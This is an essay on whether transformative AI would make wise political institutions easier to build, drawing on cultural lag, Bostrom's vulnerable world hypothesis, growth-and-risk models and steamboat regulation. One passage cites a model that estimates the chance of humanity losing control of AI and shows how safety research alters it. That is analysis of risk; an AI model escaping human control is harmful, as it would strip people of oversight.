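# Would transformative AI make wise political institutions easier to achieve?

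## What is being asked, and what is a wise institution?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects, so a system could qualify without thinking like a person, but not if hardly anyone used it, however brilliant it was. The agricultural revolution sets a high standard. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates that farming cut the land needed to support each person by a factor of a hundred, which allowed large permanent settlements to grow and then unite into states.

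An institution is a lasting set of rules and organisations through which people make and enforce collective decisions, such as a parliament, court, regulatory agency or treaty body. A single summit meeting counts only if it creates rules or a body that outlasts it.

Many writers hold that humanity's technical power is growing faster than its ability to use that power well. Geoff Mulgan and Rufus Pollock called this the "wisdom gap" in 2020, and Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap* collects similar statements, including some by John F. Kennedy, Martin Luther King and Pope Francis. AI adds to technical power but might also help people govern, so the question is whether transformative AI would, on balance, widen the gap or help close it.

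### Three separate claims

Three claims tend to travel together in this debate, although they need different evidence:

1. *The importance claim:* better technology makes good government more important.
2. *The lag claim:* institutions are falling behind the technology they have to deal with.
3. *The ease claim:* advanced AI would make good institutions easier to build.

Mulgan and Pollock, for example, write that growing power and complexity place greater demands on people to choose wisely, then add that wisdom has not kept up. The first claim is about what depends on a decision, and the second is about how well institutions are performing. Neither follows from the other, and neither bears on whether AI would help.

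Suppose a country acquires machines that can synthesise dangerous viruses. Its biosafety agency updates the rules on time every year, and AI turns out to be useless for the agency's work. Good government matters more there than it did before, but the rules have kept up with the technology and AI hasn't made governing well any easier.

The lag claim can also be true when the other claims are not. In the nineteenth century most American states raised revenue through a general property tax, which suited farming communities whose wealth was easy to see. Assessors had a much harder time finding stocks and bonds, and by 1911 personal property supplied only five per cent of New York's state taxation. The tax had fallen well behind the economy. That was unfair to owners of land and houses, but it hardly shows that bad government had become more dangerous, and a society could be in the same position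 with no prospect of help from AI.

The ease claim could be true even of a small, peaceful country whose laws are up to date and whose technology threatens nobody. If AI let its auditors check every public contract for what it now costs to check ten, good institutions would be easier to build there, even though the country was already managing and the stakes had not risen.

AI could make a competent agency easier to build than it is today and still widen the wisdom gap, if the problems facing the agency grew faster than its abilities. However easy reform becomes, someone with the power to carry it out still has to want it.

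### Four versions of the wisdom gap

The property tax example comes from William Ogburn, an American sociologist who in 1922 gave the lag claim its best-known mechanism, which he called "cultural lag". *Cultural Lag*, an encyclopedia entry, summarises his idea as the claim that parts of a culture depend on one another but change at unequal rates, which leads to "maladjustment". Ogburn distinguished material culture (machines, factories, houses, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and forms of government by which people live with those material things. When an invention changes the material conditions, the old rules stay in place for a while, fitting worse than they did before the invention and worse than their eventual replacements will.

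Ogburn tested this at length on industrial accidents. Before machine industry, accidents at work were few, and the common law of negligence coped with them reasonably well by letting an injured person sue whoever was at fault. Factories and railways then multiplied the accidents. At about the same time, court cases beginning in 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States gave employers strong legal defences. Employers escaped liability if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, if the worker's carelessness had contributed to the accident, or if a fellow worker was to blame.

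By 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in industrial occupations. Ogburn applied a later accident rate to that number and estimated 3,500 deaths that year, and some 300,000 over the four decades to 1910. The remedy that eventually spread was workmen's compensation, which pays workers according to their injury, without a lawsuit over fault. No general state law of this kind was in force before 1910, and courts struck down early attempts in Maryland, Montana and New York as unconstitutional. By the start of 1922, all but six of the 48 states had such a law. Ogburn dated the need to between 1850 and 1870 and the adjustment to about 1915, a lag of around half a century.

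Germany and Austria had passed compensation laws in the 1880s, so industrial machinery alone did not determine how long the delay lasted. Ogburn allowed that rules could in principle arrive before the technology, but only with "a very high degree of planning, prediction and control". He later cited early Buddhist India as a case where religion, rather than technology, drove change in the rest of the culture. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of Ogburn's work, points out that sociologists have discussed and criticised the concept of lag in many papers. A narrower, related concept in law is the pacing problem, the tendency of regulation to change more slowly than the technology it governs.

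In Ogburn's account, people reach a better arrangement, but late. The philosopher Bertrand Russell doubted that they were heading for one at all. His 1924 essay *Icarus or The Future of Science* replied to J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus*, which had pictured science serving human happiness. Russell argued that science mostly leaves people's desires unchanged and increases their power to satisfy them. "Science enables the holders of power to realize their purposes more fully", he wrote, which is a gain if the purposes are good and a loss if they are bad. He thought that in 1924 they were mainly bad, because the strongest collective passions were hatred of other groups and rivalry with them.

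One of his examples was the telegraph. Provincial governors and ambassadors once had to decide most things themselves because orders from the capital took too long to arrive. Telegraphs let the central government give the orders, and railways let it send troops if anyone disobeyed. These technologies made government more capable without improving its aims.

Russell also raised a difficulty for the ease claim, in the form of a joke. If physiologists discovered an injection that produced benevolence, they could kidnap the world's rulers, inject them all on the same day and bring about a golden age. But they would have to inject themselves first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Any tool for improving government faces some version of this problem, because the aims of the people who control the tool may need improving. Russell's low opinion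 of rulers is a judgement that he didn't support with measurements. As a remedy, the essay proposes a world government that begins by force and softens once its rulers feel secure, but this is speculation, and Russell partly disowned it in the closing lines.

Seventy years later the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) argued in *Pale Blue Dot* that the trouble arises because "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". In his most developed example, technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect a harmless one towards it. Sagan put the chance of an impact killing much of humanity within a century at almost one in a thousand, and thought deflection technology was more likely than that to fall into the wrong hands in the same period. He therefore recommended tracking asteroids, holding off on moving them, and using the delay, certainly decades and probably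 centuries, to "rebuild political institutions".

Sagan thought the technology should develop no faster than government improves. He still wanted to pursue science, which he thought any solution would need. His advice works for asteroids because large impacts are rare, so waiting adds little risk. It is much harder to follow when a danger is close, or when a rival will build the technology anyway.

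Ord quotes Sagan's sentence with approval and is more specific about the wisdom humanity lacks, which he describes as the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. Since such mistakes allow no second attempt, Ord wants institutions that act before the danger arrives. He also quotes Barack Obama's warning at Hiroshima in 2016 that technological progress could doom humanity without "an equivalent progress in human institutions". But Ord also writes that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and the "if at all" seems to conflict with his statement a few pages later that humanity has made progress in education and moral inclusiveness. It is more defensible to say that wisdom has grown more slowly than power, though that claim requires some way of measuring both.

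### Five tasks

These writers mean different things by wisdom. Ogburn was concerned with timely adjustment and Russell with kindly purposes. Sagan and Ord stress foresight, and Ord also stresses coordination. The working definition here is one that someone could check against an institution's record: a wise institution foresees consequences, weighs the interests affected, reaches decisions, carries them out and corrects its errors.

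An institution can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Suppose an imaginary country is preparing for a pandemic. Its health agency predicts a dangerous respiratory virus and accurately describes the likely course of an outbreak. But the agency focuses its plan on hospitals and gives little thought to people in care homes or children who would miss school. Parliament approves the money within a month. The ministry buys masks but gives nobody the job of replacing old stock, so half of them are useless when the virus comes. An inquiry later identifies all of these failures, but the government doesn't act on its findings.

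That country is good at foreseeing and deciding but poor at weighing interests, carrying out decisions and correcting mistakes. A neighbour with a worse forecast and no stockpile might fare better in the same outbreak if it noticed its mistakes within weeks and changed course. Strength at one task can even do damage, because efficient officials will do more harm than lazy ones when they carry out a badly weighed plan.

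Psychologists have studied wisdom for decades, mostly as a quality of individuals. Igor Grossmann, of the University of Waterloo, and co-authors surveyed wisdom researchers, brought experts together in Toronto in 2019, and proposed a "common model". *Wisdom in the digital age* explains that the model has two components, moral aspiration and "perspectival meta-cognition". The second is a way of monitoring one's own thinking that includes balancing different viewpoints, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and considering several perspectives in a way that suits the situation.

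The common psychological model of wisdom overlaps considerably with the five tasks. Balancing viewpoints is close to weighing interests, and people who know the limits of their knowledge are more willing to correct an error. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, a critical commentary, argues that the model draws too little on Robert Sternberg's older theory, which essentially defines wisdom as a morally grounded ability to balance different interests. That definition is even closer to the second task.

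The definitions of a wise person and a wise institution differ on whether action is required. A person can reason wisely about an epidemic without acting on it, but an institution also has to settle disagreements with a binding decision and then get masks to hospitals, which takes staff, money and legal authority. Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions state capacity, and the common model includes no equivalent.

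The psychologists are more explicit about morality. An empire bent on conquest could foresee problems, make decisions, carry them out and correct its mistakes superbly. It would fail to count as wise only because of how it weighs interests, and only if the interests of the conquered count. Russell's worry about purposes is therefore almost entirely about that one task. Making the moral part precise has not been simple for psychologists either. *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020), a reply to commentaries, sets out to clarify what morality means for wisdom and how it relates to the meta-cognitive component.

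One line of research gives some support for applying "wise", a word for a personal virtue, to a court or an agency. Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes, in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, report that wise reasoning varies dramatically across cultures, regions, economic strata and situations. If circumstances matter that much, the rules under which officials work may matter too, since those rules determine who hears which evidence and who may object. But this is still evidence about people's reasoning, and an agency full of thoughtful people can act foolishly if the law forbids them to share what they know with another agency.

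### Why the gap is hard to measure

What AI can do is easier to measure than how wise a government is. Researchers run a system on a benchmark, a set of tasks with known answers or agreed marking rules, and count the successes. A high score may reveal little about work outside the test, but researchers can at least compare two systems on the same tasks. There is no such common test for governments, only partial proxies that each leave out something important.

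| Task | A possible measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing | Accuracy of official forecasts | Dangers that nobody thought to forecast |
| Weighing interests | Which groups can vote, sue or testify | How much each interest ought to count |
| Deciding | Time from warning to law | Whether the law is any good |
| Carrying out | How promptly an agency pays claims or delivers supplies | Whether the policy deserved the effort |
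| Correcting | Time from a known failure to its repair | Failures that nobody records |

Some of these proxies are informative. Ogburn cites an Illinois commission which found that, under the old system of lawsuits, only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation had their money within two years, a clear failure to carry things out. But no formula turns such figures into a single score for wisdom, so nobody can subtract wisdom from power to measure the gap.

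Feedback can also take longer than a political career. Sagan describes how chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants and overlooked their effect on the ozone layer. A few scientists noticed the danger, and by 1994 production had almost stopped. Although the correction looks good, Sagan expected it to take about a century to learn whether humanity had avoided real harm. Successful prevention is even harder to credit, because a pandemic that never starts looks the same whether an agency stopped it or was lucky.

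Psychologists have similar trouble with individuals. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* describes a proposed distinction between general wisdom, which is about life and other people, and personal wisdom, which is about oneself. The distinction is proposed because people may handle their own difficulties quite differently from how they think about other people's. Similarly, a written pandemic plan is evidence of what an agency knows but may be a poor guide to what it will do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Wisdom* lists distinguishing wisdom from similar constructs as one of the field's current challenges.

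Even figures that look firm can depend on value judgements. Ogburn took the end date of his half-century of lag from the statute books, but the start date was his judgement of when American industry had injured enough people that compensation was due. An employer who believed that workers accepted the risks along with the job could have replied that no law was overdue and the lag was zero. More accident statistics would not have settled that dispute, because it was about who ought to bear the cost. Ogburn met a deeper form of the problem with legislatures. He suspected that electing representatives by locality no longer suited a country whose interests divided by class and occupation, but he wrote that "we do not know" what should replace it.

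## Does more powerful technology make good government more important?

People usually argue that more powerful technology makes good government more important because it lets a single decision have larger effects, some of which cannot be undone. On this view, a government can no longer rely on learning from its mistakes.

Two nuclear tests that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) illustrate the last step. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a new hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds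 of lithium in the bomb would react, but both did. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Physicists could learn from their mistake about lithium at Castle Bravo because they survived it. If they had instead been wrong in calculating that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to correct the error. Similarly, American states could adopt workmen's compensation half a century late because the country survived the delay, though the delay did terrible harm. Correction is one of the five tasks of a wise institution, but it is impossible after a fatal error, so the institution has to foresee such an error and prevent it.

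### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A small yearly risk adds up to a large one over enough years. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for a century falls to about 37 per cent.

At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years is also about 37 per cent. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe practically certain eventually, but a falling risk may not. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 82 per cent.

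The same sums show what better government would be worth. Suppose a reform halves the yearly risk, whatever it happens to be:

| Yearly risk before reform | Chance of surviving a century | Chance after halving the risk | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 1% | 37% | 61% | 24 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.6 |

The top two rows clearly support the claim that more powerful technology makes good government more important, since the same reform is worth about five times as much when the danger is ten times greater. But in the bottom row, where the risk is 10 per cent a year, a government that halves the risk achieves almost nothing over the century as a whole. It would have to nearly eliminate the risk to make a substantial difference.

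### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom thinks technology might lead to something like the bottom row. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

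As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his scenario, a government could close the physics departments, but some of the dismissed students would work out why they had closed. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities.

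Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

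The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is today. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is also no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have widely varied motives, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

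He distinguishes four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Nuclear rivals, each of which could strike first and escape retaliation |
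| 2b | A great many actors gain incentives to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | Careful, well-coordinated people set off a disaster that they didn't foresee | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

Partial measures do little against Type 1 vulnerabilities. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a world of eight billion contains eight thousand of them. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could range over several factors of ten. Halving the residual makes a difference only if that number is between four and eight thousand. If the plausible range covers four factors of ten, that band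 is about 7.5 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

Bostrom therefore considers two much stronger remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept nearly every attempt at mass destruction. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would classify the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of global output.

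The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons not to. Surveillance at home can't stop two nuclear rivals from attacking each other, and it may make matters worse. As Bostrom notes, the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens.

Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before building these safeguards, because the warning could be as short as hours or days, while a surveillance system would take many years to build and an international agreement can take decades. Even the Cold War's constant threat of annihilation produced only limited disarmament. If government has to be good when a danger arrives, the work of improving it has to come earlier. This is his most useful argument for the claim that more powerful technology makes good government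 more important, and it applies to much milder remedies as well.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### The danger in the remedy

The obvious objection is that a state able to watch everyone could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Bostrom raises it himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one. (Whether AI would help regimes entrench themselves in this way is a later question.)

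He replies that designers could build safeguards into the system, so that it needs permission from several independent bodies to operate and shows each official only what the task requires. He adds that a well-meant project started in calm times might prevent a cruder one started in a panic after the first cities have been destroyed, and that even if the project raised the risk of totalitarianism, the protection might be worth it.

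The reply about timing has some force, since frightened publics do accept harsh measures. But it depends on a system set up in calm times staying in trustworthy hands, and Bostrom concedes that whether the safeguards would work in practice needs further study. Whether protection might be worth the risk depends on the probabilities of both devastation and permanent tyranny, since neither could be corrected. Suppose universal surveillance cuts the yearly chance of devastation from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent but brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. The chance of ending the century free of both is then about 33 per cent, slightly worse than the 37 per cent without surveillance.

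Bostrom says his argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. Under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose order on everyone else would be enough. Such a superpower might be very good at carrying out decisions but terrible at weighing interests. He leaves the overall verdict open and describes the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other considerations.

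### Progress can also buy safety

In Bostrom's view, each new invention brings another chance of disaster. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress can make long-term survival more likely. They are concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which is much worse than the devastation Bostrom describes.

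Part of their argument is that faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe before it reaches a safe one. Humanity has a 37 per cent chance of getting through if the passage takes a century, and a 61 per cent chance if progress is twice as fast. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the risk would then continue for ever. If no safe stage lies ahead, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed, so acceleration can't make the final outcome worse.

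That leaves open why later stages should be any safer, and here Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring in wealth and policy. Their hazard function, which gives the rate of catastrophe at time *t*, is

$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\, A_t^{\alpha}\, x_t^{\beta}$$

*A* is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume. The policy choice *x*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that maximum that society does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The constant $\bar{\delta}$ sets the scale of the danger, and the exponents α and β determine how strongly the danger responds to technology and policy, respectively. α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1.

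Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption at the old level and puts the whole gain into safety, *x* halves, which divides the doubled hazard by four and leaves it at half its original level. Because β exceeds α, a richer society can always be safer than a poorer one without consuming less.

A society also has to want to make that trade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who weighs consumption against survival. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption does less for them, while survival becomes more valuable because they have a better life to lose. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the planner at first accepts rising risk for growth and later spends so heavily on safety that risk falls towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.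 If the value of extra consumption falls too slowly, catastrophe is certain in the long run, even under the best policy.

In the simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the risk of catastrophe today is 0.1 per cent a year, and risk starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent, and a sudden leap of ten years' worth of technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. This favours growth, but only slightly, and the inputs are illustrative. The 0.1 per cent matches an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and the exponents were chosen partly to make the graph clear.

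In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe the growth rate that minimises risk as "typically positive" and say it may easily be high.

### When speed helps and when it hurts

The result depends on where the danger comes from. So far the danger has come from having a technology, so the risk grows with the time spent at a risky level. Danger can also come from developing a technology, as in Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, making the same inventions sooner doesn't change the total risk, and the only way to reduce it is to make fewer of them.

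Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without any policy response, acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ equals 1, and raises total risk if ζ is above 1, which might happen if hurried experiments interfere with one another. With a good policy response, acceleration lowers risk over a wider range of ζ, particularly where one safety measure covers many experiments. For example, testing a city's wastewater for new pathogens covers every laboratory in the city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the effect remains ambiguous and that other plausible models could give the opposite result.

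Delay isn't automatically useful either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger systems and research on safety. Slowing down by itself leaves each advance just as dangerous and adds months in which the existing system could do harm, so it helps only if the time is used for safety research. In Gan's scenario, the chance of humanity losing control of AI is 75 per cent at full speed. It drops to 8 per cent if the company first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the full-speed path while still giving safety whatever computing power it can spare. The inputs are a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The result still shows that a government ordering a pause would need to know how the time would be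 used.

### The planner in the growth model

In the growth model, the planner is a remarkably good government. It knows how dangerous each technology is, makes one decision for everyone, and carries it out perfectly. It can discount the future at an ordinary rate, but it has to keep responding as technology advances. In the simulation, technology grows at 2 per cent a year while consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 per cent, because a growing share of what society could consume goes to safety. In the very long run that share approaches 100 per cent. Ord estimated that spending aimed specifically at existential risk was about 100 million dollars in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters, but the share spent on safety would still have to rise enormously.

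They also show the pacing problem in its most extreme form, where policy doesn't respond to technology at all. Suppose the hazard is technology multiplied by *x*, and *x* falls on a fixed schedule, as $(1+t)^{-2}$, whatever technology does. If technology grows slowly, as $(1+t)^{1/2}$, the total risk over all time is finite and survival is possible. If it grows as $(1+t)^{3/2}$, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Safety policy is the same in both cases, but in the second, technology grows too fast for it.

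The disagreement about speed is therefore largely about what makes government better. Faster growth brings good safety policy sooner if policy improves with wealth and technology, but slower growth gives policy a chance to catch up if it improves with time, as people build trust and reform their institutions. Bostrom makes the second point when he argues that there is reason to delay the riskiest inventions if civilisation is gradually becoming better at handling black balls.

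There is good reason to doubt that real governments resemble the planner. In a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh examined why governments and markets are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk. Much of the benefit goes to future generations and people in other countries, who do not vote in the country that pays.

Rivalry is a further difficulty. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft of the growth model, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a country becomes. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found something similar in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Beyond a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI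 has a negative expected value, whereas a single planner would stop.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if policy is not optimal, the benefit of acceleration may shrink or even reverse, and that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies. Enthusiasts for growth tend to mention the condition more briefly. For example, *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article that welcomes the model, uses the words "Assuming adequate governance" to introduce its statement that rich nations can solve problems as they arise.

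### Sceptics about catastrophe

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that anyone can put useful numbers on such dangers. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he points out that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.001 mostly reflects how confident the assessor feels. This is a fair criticism of every yearly percentage in this section, and equally of Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, which works out at about 0.18 per cent a year.

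Pinker's example of a false alarm is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. The world spent about 100 billion dollars on preparations, but many countries and small businesses that did not prepare also avoided trouble. The unprepared countries serve as a rough control group, which strengthens his argument. No such comparison exists for nuclear war or a man-made pandemic, which would also harm countries that had ignored the warnings.

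The world has gone about eighty years since 1945 without devastation on Bostrom's scale. If the yearly risk had been 5 per cent, the chance of such a run would have been under 2 per cent, so the risk was probably lower. But the chance would have been about 45 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The record is too short to distinguish confidently between those last two risks, though the difference matters a great deal over a century. It also provides little evidence about weapons that nobody has invented yet.

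Bostrom's Type 1 technologies by definition make mass destruction easy. Pinker's argument for calm about terrorism doesn't cover them, because it depends on mass destruction requiring a conspiracy. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he reasons that more destructive plots take longer to prepare and become less likely to succeed as preparation goes on, though he accepts that an attack with a horrendous death toll remains conceivable.

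Pinker also worries that talk of doom makes people fatalistic. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they should concentrate on themselves and those they love. If people react this way, warnings could weaken the public support that good government needs. This is a reason to describe risks accurately and to say what can be done about them, but it has no bearing on how large the risks are.

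Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a different objection in *Democratising Risk*. They think catastrophic risks are real, but they accuse the field's dominant school, in which they include Bostrom and Ord, of technological determinism. This is the belief that technologies will arrive whatever societies decide. Their main example is Ord, who ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years and accepts that slowing it down could help, but recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp think this recommendation rests either on determinism or on an unstated wish to have the technology.

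The charge fits some writing about technology better than it fits Bostrom. His hypothesis is conditional, and he favours forgoing particular inventions, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also argues that even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, governments and funders can influence the order, so that vaccines come before the pathogens they protect against. But he dismisses a general halt to technology as unrealistic, and adds that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that many people would disagree. On his definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as nuclear extinction would.

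Their criticism strengthens the claim that more powerful technology makes good government more important. If societies can refuse or delay a technology, governments have to do more than cope with its arrival. They also have to decide whether and when to allow it, a consequential decision that they can get wrong. Cremer and Kemp also ask who should decide, since a risk that looks acceptable to one group may look reckless to another. They want citizens to deliberate on such choices, including Bostrom's surveillance proposal, instead of leaving them to a small circle of experts.

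### Which premises the importance claim needs

More powerful technology can make good government more important even if it is not a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Suppose a new technology raises the yearly risk of irreversible disaster from 0.1 to 1 per cent for thirty years, after which people find a reliable defence. Civilisation would have about a 74 per cent chance of surviving those years. A government that halved the risk would raise that chance by 12 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points at the old level of risk. Good government matters whether one favours faster or slower technological progress. Sagan wanted dangerous technology to wait for better politics, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner would usually welcome faster growth, but both positions depend on a government that acts on the danger.

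The argument does require that technology can increase the harm from a bad decision, and that some of this harm is permanent or very slow to repair. Nuclear arsenals are enough to show that technology can increase the harm. It is harder to prove that any particular technology could do such lasting harm, but extinction is permanent by definition, and Pinker's doubts are about how likely it is.

The claim also requires that government can change the outcome. In the growth model, if β were no greater than α, no policy could keep risk down for ever without consumption falling towards zero, and good government could at most delay catastrophe. Government would also have little to do if a technology were harmless however people used it. The claim therefore applies to technologies that are dangerous but manageable.

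## How did governments bring earlier technologies under control?

The United States took 36 years to manage the danger of steam boilers tolerably well. The first major boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the Washington in 1816. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. Historians have estimated the number of explosions and the amount of traffic each year, so steamboats offer an unusually good test of what regulation achieved.

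### Two steamboat laws

At first nobody knew why steam boilers burst. Mashaw (2008) explains in *Administration and "The Democracy"* that Americans were using steam engines well before they understood them. Some people blamed careless crews, while others thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Voulgaris writes in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* that Philadelphia's city council investigated an explosion in 1817, but no regulation followed.

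In 1830 a boiler on the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians often call this the first federal grant for scientific research. The Institute disproved the theory that hydrogen caused such explosions and showed that a boiler could burst violently without any sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 it gave Congress a draft law that set a minimum thickness for boiler plates and required tests at three times normal pressure.

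Congress acted only after three more steamboat disasters killed over 300 people between April and June 1838, and its law left out nearly all of the Institute's technical advice. District judges appointed the inspectors, though most judges knew little about steam engines. Boat owners paid five dollars per inspection, and the inspector had only to find the boiler "fit for use". Owners could shop around, so inspectors who wanted the fees had a reason to be lenient.

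The 1838 Act relied mainly on punishment after an accident. In its first ten years federal prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted escaped some or all of their penalties. Two of the few specific rules may have made boats more dangerous. One required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which could sometimes set off an explosion. The other required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to manoeuvre that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

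The Steamboat Act of 1852 created a board of nine supervising inspectors, with salaried local inspectors under them. Each year inspectors had to test every boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which exposes weak metal without a steam explosion. They also licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke the licences. If inspectors in one district ordered repairs, the owner could no longer get the order changed in another. The supervisors met at least once a year to write rules, so they could apply lessons from accidents without waiting for Congress.

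### What the laws achieved

In 1857 the inspectors reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years since the second law, compared with 1,571 in the five years before it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which tended to exaggerate. In the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. But even if the earlier figure is halved to correct for this, it is still about two and a half times the later one.

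The unpublished draft *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, by the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), combines records of steamboat explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year from 1825 to 1860. Travel grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, while the yearly number of explosions rose from 4 to 16. Newspapers therefore had more explosions to report even though each mile of travel had become much safer.

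| Period | Explosions per million person-miles (average of yearly rates) |
|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.044 |
| 1833–37 | 0.023 |
| 1839–43 | 0.010 |
| 1848–52 | 0.008 |
| 1853–60 | 0.002 |

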